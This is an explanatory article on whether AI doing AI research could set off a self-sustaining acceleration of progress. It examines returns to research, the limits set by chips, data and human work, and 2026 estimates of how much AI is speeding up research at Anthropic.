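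Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of research much more than others. Suppose that training a model takes two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computation, and that AI can improve only the second. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency $A$ follows from adding their costs:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

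As with the weak links described earlier, the part that AI cannot improve sets a limit, here by keeping the total cost from falling below 50 units. The second process makes up half of the total cost at first, 9% once it is ten times as efficient, and 1% once it is a hundred times as efficient. Loop strength falls in proportion to that share, since improving a tiny part of the cost hardly affects the next model. A loop that started at a strength of 1.5 would be down to 1 by the time AI had doubled the efficiency of the second process.

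A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves has little room left for improvement. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations use a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take far more resources to test. Once the easier gains ran out, the spurt would stall until AI also became good at developing new architectures.

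When AI does the research itself, two parts of the feedback loop can also improve at different rates. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Standard growth models don't distinguish between the two, so they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

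If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes more plentiful for the tasks it can already do, but the remaining tasks are still limited by how fast people can work. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computing power is spread over more and more tasks, leaving less for each. In both cases growth can rise for a while, but whichever of efficiency and capability improves more slowly eventually limits it. Tadepalli therefore counts an acceleration as self-sustaining only if the growth rate would keep rising however far the technology advanced.

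### How much a limit helps

People who fear a runaway can accept nearly all of this and remain worried, because the limits may only take effect after AI has become dangerous. Ord agrees on this point. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. Safety research might not speed up as much, and companies and governments would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each advance. Larger jumps between models would also leave fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately capable ones, and the leading company could pull far ahead of a rival only a few months behind it.

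The simulated burst supports the same conclusion. Six years of progress at the recent pace would multiply effective computing power, a measure that counts better software as extra hardware, by a million. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that such an increase might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A company that started with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts would then have 30 million that were better than any human expert. Six years' worth of progress is the lowest limit in the simulation, though a weak feedback loop might take a long time to reach it.

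Those who expect gradual change can object that the burst may never begin or may end almost at once. In about 40% of the simulated cases, loop strength starts below 1, so progress slows after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden note that researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that feedback in software alone could improve algorithms more than tenfold. The simulation also starts from complete automation and leaves out every delay caused by people, which removes the weak links that economists consider most important. But it also leaves out growth in computing power, which would make progress faster.

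The estimated ceiling could be too high or too low. Davidson and Houlden assume that the loop weakens steadily as software approaches its limit, but they admit that it might weaken much sooner, if large gains need huge experiments, or stay strong until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. Nobody has direct evidence about either case, because no AI system has come close to such a limit. The loop's initial strength is easier to study, since researchers can compare the effort put into improving AI software with how much the software has improved.

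## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, loop strength would equal the returns to research. Today, AI helps people with only part of their research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the returns to research by the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability and by the effect of that capability on research. They consider the product arguably the most important thing to track when judging whether AI progress will sustain its own acceleration.

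### The three-factor condition

In the standard equation, research effort speeds up the growth of algorithmic efficiency with elasticity $\lambda$, and rising difficulty slows it with elasticity $\beta$. Suppose that one percent more efficiency also raises AI capability by $\kappa$ percent, and that one percent more capability raises research effort by $\rho$ percent, with human labour, hardware and data held fixed. One percent more efficiency then raises effort by $\rho\kappa$ percent, which speeds up growth by $\lambda\rho\kappa$ percent. The growth rate keeps rising only if this gain is larger than $\beta$, or

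$$\underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{\beta}}_{\text{returns to research}} \times \underbrace{\rho}_{\text{response of effort to capability}} \times \underbrace{\kappa}_{\text{response of capability to efficiency}} > 1.$$

Returns of 2 would not sustain the feedback if one percent better algorithms raised research effort by only 0.4%, because loop strength would be 0.8, below the required 1. An estimate of returns above 1 is therefore weak evidence that the present loop can sustain itself, although it matters a great deal for a future in which AI does all the research. The condition also leaves out the extra chips and data that a company can buy as its AI earns more.

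### Measuring the three factors

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the returns to research equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio was about 5 for computer chips. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, the returns are 1. If efficiency instead grows ninefold a year, which is two triplings, the returns are 2.

Research effort combines people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending, reasoning that a company that spends sensibly gets about the same progress from the last dollar spent on each. If half the money went to staff and half to chips, and staff doubled every year while chips quadrupled, effort would grow about 2.8-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock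 of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

The missing figure is how much companies spend on running AI for their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI did not say what it had reached.

How much capability rises with efficiency is easier to estimate, once there is a scale for capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score. Models trained with ten times as much computation score about 15 points higher. If better algorithms have the same effect as extra computation, a tenfold gain in efficiency also adds about 15 points.

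They convert points into percentages by defining capability as $e$ raised to the power of the score, which makes the response about 6.5. The choice of scale doesn't affect the strength of the loop. If points were half as large, better algorithms would add twice as many, but each point would do half as much for research.

The remaining question is how much research effort responds to more capable AI. In a note on the paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it call the link from capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. A company could measure it directly by giving randomly chosen research teams a more capable model and comparing their progress with that of other teams. Nobody has published such a trial, so Cunningham and colleagues instead calculate how large the response would have to be for the feedback to sustain itself.

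### Estimates of the returns to research

The broadest set of estimates for software comes from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data concern Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers improved from 2013 to 2024. They measured research effort by the number of test runs completed each day, and efficiency by how much less computation each version needed to play equally well. They then fitted the standard equation to the whole history, allowing for random jumps such as a large gain in 2020, when the program adopted a neural network.

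For four other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by counting the people who had written relevant papers. They started with a very wide range of assumptions about the returns and used that one rate to narrow it.

| Field | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1, from its standard error |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
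| Learning by trial and error (amount of practice needed) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Only one range lies entirely above 1, and it is for a field fairly different from modern AI. The ranges were also calculated assuming the measure of effort is accurate. Counting authors gives a leading researcher and a student equal weight, and leaves out the chips they use.

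The chess data also show how dividing growth rates can overstate the returns to research. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which suggests returns of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This shortcut works only when growth is steady. On the fitted values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, testing was growing too slowly to offset the rising difficulty, so the growth rate of efficiency would have been falling by about a sixth each year.

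Steady growth causes a different problem, because it is hard to show that effort caused results when both rise smoothly. Erdil and colleagues could not establish statistically that the number of researchers had any effect on American productivity, even with 66 years of data.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, adapts these estimates to AI that can do all AI research. It defines returns as the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. If each doubling of software takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, returns are about 1.7, and if it takes three times as much, they are about 0.6.

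Eth and Davidson give most weight to the vision estimate of 1.4. They think the true figure could be up to twice as high because the estimate omits improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps twice as high again because it measures reductions in the computation needed for existing abilities, not gains in new ones. This takes their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. The adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements, and together they could move the answer to either side of 1.

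The threshold also matters less in the first year, because software could improve quickly even with returns below it. Forethought calculates that if software were doubling every month when AI took over the research, returns of 0.7 would still allow a roughly 30-fold improvement in a little under a year.

Later estimates have mostly been higher. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts the central estimates for three subfields of AI between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

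### Faster software progress, with a complication

In February 2026, Ho of Epoch AI argued in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that many calculations had underestimated software progress. They assumed that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell to a third of its previous level every year. Ho's best guess is that it falls to a tenth, with an 80% range from a half to a fiftieth. The older figure covered only pretraining, while Ho's also includes the later stages of training, which have become much more important.

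Ho expects the change to raise estimated returns several-fold. Dividing growth rates gives a smaller increase. A tenfold gain is about 2.1 triplings, so if research effort still triples every year, the estimate slightly more than doubles.

The evidence for any single rate is poor. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and the published error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Two of the estimates Ho lists put progress at threefold a year and another at sixfold, so tenfold is not the consensus. Ho also reports Whitfill's criticism that the growth rate in one of Ho's own papers might be up to nine times too high, because the paper assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time.

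A faster rate might also be due less to research than it appears. In experiments Ho describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in a very small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. As companies built larger models, the transformer would therefore have kept raising measured efficiency without any further research. Dividing all those gains by the growth in effort makes research look more productive than it was.

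Better training data raises a similar problem. Ho thinks it may account for most software progress, and AI companies spend billions of dollars on it, but the usual measures of research effort count only people and chips. If spending on data has grown faster than spending on those, the returns to research effort are lower than they look. Ho came to think an explosion driven by software alone was less likely, despite the higher rate of progress.

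### A calibration for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues use the older threefold rate of software progress and assume that research effort also tripled each year, so the returns to research are 1. If capability responds to efficiency at 6.5, loop strength reaches 1 when research effort responds to capability at 1/6.5, or about 0.15. To reach that threshold, each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on these assumptions Anthropic's loop would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

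For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087,$$

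or about 9% a point. Loop strength is then $1 \times 0.087 \times 6.5$, or about 0.56. At that level the feedback would amplify progress without sustaining its acceleration.

METR's note calls its calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The table shows how much the result depends on each input. Only the first row comes from Cunningham and colleagues. Every other row changes one assumption and keeps the rest, including research effort that triples every year.

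| Change to the calibration | Gain per point needed | Gain per point estimated | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows sixfold a year | 9.4% | 8.7% | 0.92 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7.3% | 8.7% | 1.18 |
| The gain per point rose steadily from zero | 15.4% | 17.3% by the end | 1.13 |
| AI made engineers twice as productive, not four times | 15.4% | 4.3% | 0.28 |
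| Researchers' work is a third of research effort | 15.4% | 2.9% | 0.19 |
| Dividing growth rates overstates returns as much as in chess | 45% | 8.7% | 0.19 |

If research effort grows threefold a year, efficiency growth of just over sevenfold a year, well inside Ho's range, pushes loop strength above 1. But faster progress probably requires faster growth in effort. Ho is unsure whether software progress was already tenfold a year before companies began to invest heavily in the later stages of training. If the faster pace is recent, it coincided with the rapid spread of AI assistance inside those companies, which also counts as research effort. If effort grew fivefold a year, tenfold efficiency growth would give a loop strength of 0.81.

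The 9% a point is also only an average. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more as AI improves, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point had risen in a straight line from zero in February 2025, it would have reached about 17% by the end of the period, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold even though the average was still 9%.

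The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from engineers' own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely exaggerated, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. The figure also comes from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it may not correspond to the 16-point improvement between Sonnet and Opus.

More importantly, research speeds up less than engineers do if experiments still need the same chips. Salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a leading model, by one estimate. If that is also the share of research effort that AI speeds up, making engineers four times as fast raises total effort by only about 60%. With this correction and the two changes that favour a runaway (tenfold efficiency growth and a steadily rising gain per point), the loop strength is 0.79.

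A value below 1 therefore seems more likely than not for the period the calibration covers. But the last correction will weaken as AI does more research by itself instead of helping an engineer, because people's share of the work will then no longer limit how much AI can add.

Research spending provides a separate check on the strength of the feedback. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computation imply that one extra point on the index is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. How much those copies add to research depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI. If a point is worth 30% more copies, that share would have to be about half for the point to add 15% to research effort. If it is worth only 15% more, even the whole budget would barely be enough. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the required share falls to between a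 quarter and a half. Cunningham and colleagues believe the actual share is still small compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments, but no company publishes it.

### Where the trends lead

In a later calibration, Tadepalli examines whether recent trends would eventually produce a self-sustaining acceleration if they continued. A loop strength of 0.56 today is compatible with either answer. Tadepalli's condition for such an acceleration requires returns above 1 in both efficiency (the work AI does per chip) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do).

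Tadepalli estimates the capability part from how long people take to do different research tasks and from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests, which has doubled every four to seven months. The estimate is 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for the efficiency part is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that vary each input at random within its uncertainty, Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration 49% of the time.

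The odds are close to even, and this estimate applies only if computing power for training and experiments doesn't hold research back, since the model leaves both out. A more useful finding is that the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

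AI companies could supply much of that knowledge. Outside estimates of efficiency have been especially uncertain since 2024, because companies stopped saying how much computation they used to train their models. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish those figures, along with how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. They would also like companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Since that would be expensive, they suggest, as a substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

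## Whether compute, data and human work limit the feedback

Better software lets a company run more AI systems as researchers on the same chips. But those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed, the extra researchers may mostly wait for their turn to use them. Estimates of the returns to research can't show how serious this problem is, because they come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year.

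### When more researchers stop helping

The answer depends on how well careful thinking can make up for fewer experiments. This is again an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, now between research labour, $L$, and computing power for research, $K$. A common formula for the pace of progress, with the two inputs weighted equally, is

$$P = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

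The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when labour increases and computing power doesn't.

| Increase in research labour | $\sigma$ = 1/2 | $\sigma$ = 5/7 | $\sigma$ = 5/6 | $\sigma$ = 1 | $\sigma$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
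| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, computing power is a bottleneck, and even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would eventually hit a ceiling. There is no ceiling when $\sigma$ is 1 or higher. The columns differ much less in the first row than in the last, so we would learn little about where the ceiling is from the early stages of automation.

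Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to a loop in which AI can replace any researcher and hardware is fixed. If $\sigma$ is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that the returns to research, $\lambda/\beta$, exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the returns counts. With salaries at about a third of development costs, the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite would shrink to between 0.4 and 0.6. If $\sigma$ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

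### What AI companies bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure $\sigma$. Computing has become much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with computing power should respond by buying far more of it per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

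The first specification, which treats raw computing power as the input, gives an elasticity of 2.58. This means that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee. On this estimate, a limited supply of chips would not hold back runaway feedback.

The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. As models grew, each experiment took more computing, so its price rose faster than wages even though chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

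Whitfill and Wu do not choose between these opposite answers. The first specification uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it changed the estimate enormously.

The data are also weak. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio never changed. But a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and the second specification is supposed to measure how companies respond to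 the price of those experiments.

Most of the robustness checks produce the same split. One of them, which calculates computing prices differently, lowers the first estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. (With equal weights it would still put the ceiling at more than 300 times the current pace, which would reassure nobody.)

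Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed. They read the limited data as suggesting that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow that way.

### Ways around a shortage of chips

Sceptics often borrow their estimates from other industries. A study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7, close to the value in the second column of the table, where progress never becomes six times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, reports that economic estimates in general imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times the current pace.

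Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. Studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by several powers of ten. Most also look at short periods, and long-run estimates are higher. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has few uses for them at first, but it can reorganise around them over the years. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise in a similar way within days or weeks.

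The studies also account for extra workers but not for better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median estimate was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

Davidson adds that researchers need experiments rather than computation itself, and software can reduce the computation each experiment uses. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Research labour and experiments then grow together. In the formula above, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress whatever $\sigma$ is, so the bottleneck disappears.

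A fixed supply of chips could limit the feedback if experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because the chips can support only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that small experiments may be enough. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply. Davidson argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if such experiments were essential, but it did not.

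Davidson concludes that the elasticity $\sigma$ is probably between 5/6 and 1, based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. At those values, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress 10 to 32 times as fast, so even a real ceiling might take effect too late to prevent a dramatic burst. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training computation would rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Such a wide range seems appropriate, because nobody has measured the elasticity in conditions like these.

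### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Another possible explanation for why algorithmic progress did not slow down is that larger training runs made existing algorithms look better. The transformer's growing lead over the older LSTM design suggests this.

According to a widely used estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To trace these gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 22-fold improvement, but combining all the changes in training gave only 7.9-fold, because their effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for innovations the researchers did not test, such as better data, raised the total to about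 76-fold, which is still almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

Most of the missing gains seem to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer's lead reached 352-fold at the scale of 2023's models. Better division of computation between larger models and more data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and this change also matters more at larger scales. Everything else they included contributed only a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold, within a factor of seven of the original estimate.

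The extrapolation is long, because none of the test models had more than 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also leaves out the gains since 2023 from training models to reason. But most of the gains still came from scale when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the key difference between the two designs by a quarter.

If this is right, a company with a fixed stock of chips would get much less out of automated research than past progress suggests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let $T$ be the computation used for training, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $C$ the resulting capability, with

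$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

With $T$ at 100 and $A$ at 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling $A$ to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Raising $A$ further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. A shortage of chips could also stop researchers from noticing a good algorithm, because one that excels in large runs may look mediocre in a small test.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest it may reflect what researchers were looking for. Computing power was growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to seek algorithms that worked well in larger runs. They had little reason to seek algorithms for much bigger computers than anyone had, and no way to test them. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware would have a different goal and might find ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

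That is plausible, but the evidence from small models is not very encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's team estimated progress in the first stage of training at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. If research effort tripled every year, the slower rate would imply returns to research of only about 0.37, well below the threshold. The true returns could be higher, because probably only a small part of that effort went into improving small models.

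Experiments could settle some of this. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have proposed giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest checking how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests.

### Data and human judgement

Better training data may account for most of what gets counted as algorithmic progress, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that some of these gains can happen only once. After a company filters the junk out of its collection of web pages, filtering them again won't bring the same benefit. Gundlach and colleagues add that most historical web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the creators of one newer dataset reported a tenfold gain.

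Data for the later stages of training could be less of a bottleneck. Much of it consists of practice problems with a way of checking the answers, and AI systems could help write those. This should be easiest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Good practice material would be harder to produce for tasks whose results take months to appear.

Human work also limits the feedback, because research would have to wait for people to do the tasks that AI cannot. Tadepalli uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete to estimate how quickly the human share of research shrinks. On the central estimate, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work that people still do, so five doublings would leave them with about 1% of the work they started with. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, the amount of work AI does per chip was a tighter constraint than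 the range of tasks it can do. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

Both conclusions depend on automation reaching the difficult tasks on schedule. Tadepalli assumes that an AI able to complete tasks of a certain length can do *every* research task of that length or shorter. A researcher may take only five minutes to choose between two projects but need years of experience to choose well. In this model, AI would have taken over that decision long ago.

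A METR test described by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI agents still run out of good ideas sooner than people do. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements very cheaply, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time the run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may keep improving the training speed for longer.

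### Whether the wider economy slows the loop or feeds it

The arguments so far hold the stock of chips fixed. But an AI company whose models improve can earn more and buy more chips, so a bottleneck in one year might disappear the next. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback that could remove such bottlenecks. Advances in one field of research can speed up research in others, and higher output can pay for more research in all of them.

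Two fields that could not sustain accelerating growth separately may do so together. Suppose a 1% advance in software raises the pace of software progress by 0.5% and the pace of chip progress by 0.6%, while a 1% advance in chips raises the pace of chip progress by 0.5% and the pace of software progress by 0.6%. On its own, each field's growth rate would fall, because its pace would rise by less than its level. If both fields advance by 1%, the pace of each rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates rise. Davidson and colleagues show that growth becomes explosive when technological and economic feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

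In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The 5% seems modest, but fully automating software research seems a much larger step, so the six years are not a forecast from today. The simulation also bases its speed on recent trends in AI progress, which expensive growth in hardware helped sustain. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but many economists doubt it will. Ord's argument about generation time also implies that a real economy would stop following such a curve before it reached infinity.

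Cunningham and colleagues give a related condition for a single AI company. They add to the three-factor loop strength what the company gains by spending its extra revenue on chips and data. Their rough calibration implies a loop strength of about 0.56. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort, and the benefits of extra data are left out, the total passes 1 once each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the company's spending on chips by about 4%.

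That threshold looks low. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If a company's revenue and chip spending both tripled over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the increase would be about 7% a point. But better models account for only part of the growth, because customers were also still learning to use the older ones, and companies financed much of their spending with investors' money. The calculation also assumes that a company can buy more chips without raising their price, which may be true for one company but not for a whole industry competing for the output of the same few factories.

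Feedback through the economy as a whole is far weaker at present. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Gains of that size would not pay for much extra AI research.

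AI investment also can't keep growing much faster than the economy that pays for it. A budget that started at 1% of national income and tripled every year would exceed national income in a little over four years. Investment therefore has to slow down unless AI speeds up the rest of the economy first. Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility "running out of GDP". Electricity could become scarce before funding does.

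Local opposition is already stopping some data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. Fewer data centres would also slow progress in algorithms if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the benefits of the most valuable algorithmic advances appear only in very large training runs.

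## What has been observed in AI research so far

If chips, data or human judgement were already holding AI research back, cheap AI labour would do little to speed it up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. METR staff had examined the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers between 12 August and 29 October 2026.

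### Two years of progress in one

METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly the scores of the company's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and estimated the recent rise at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before.

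The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 estimate may be lower because the scores understate Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case some of the acceleration never happened, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's staff disagreed among themselves, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can grade.

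The share due to AI is even harder to estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably mattered substantially in late 2025. If the pace of progress exactly doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring as a leading cause, and another favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

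### How much extra labour a doubling takes

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through more training computation and better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so algorithmic progress must more than double its pace. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them, $\sigma$, is 1, then tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same supply of chips takes nine times the labour.

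The table shows the increases required for different starting points. If algorithms used to supply a share $s$ of all progress, they have to improve $1 + 1/s$ times as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double, and labour has to rise by the square of that factor.

| Earlier share of progress from algorithms | Required speed-up in algorithms | Required increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
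| 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 67% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 80% | 2.25 times | 5.1 times |
| 100% | 2 times | 4 times |

Both the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, so Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times the labour.

Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at this pace, AI must be multiplying labour about tenfold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model estimate their own productivity gain at about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The two figures are close, but Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and self-reports of productivity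 have a poor record of accuracy, which weakens the match as evidence.

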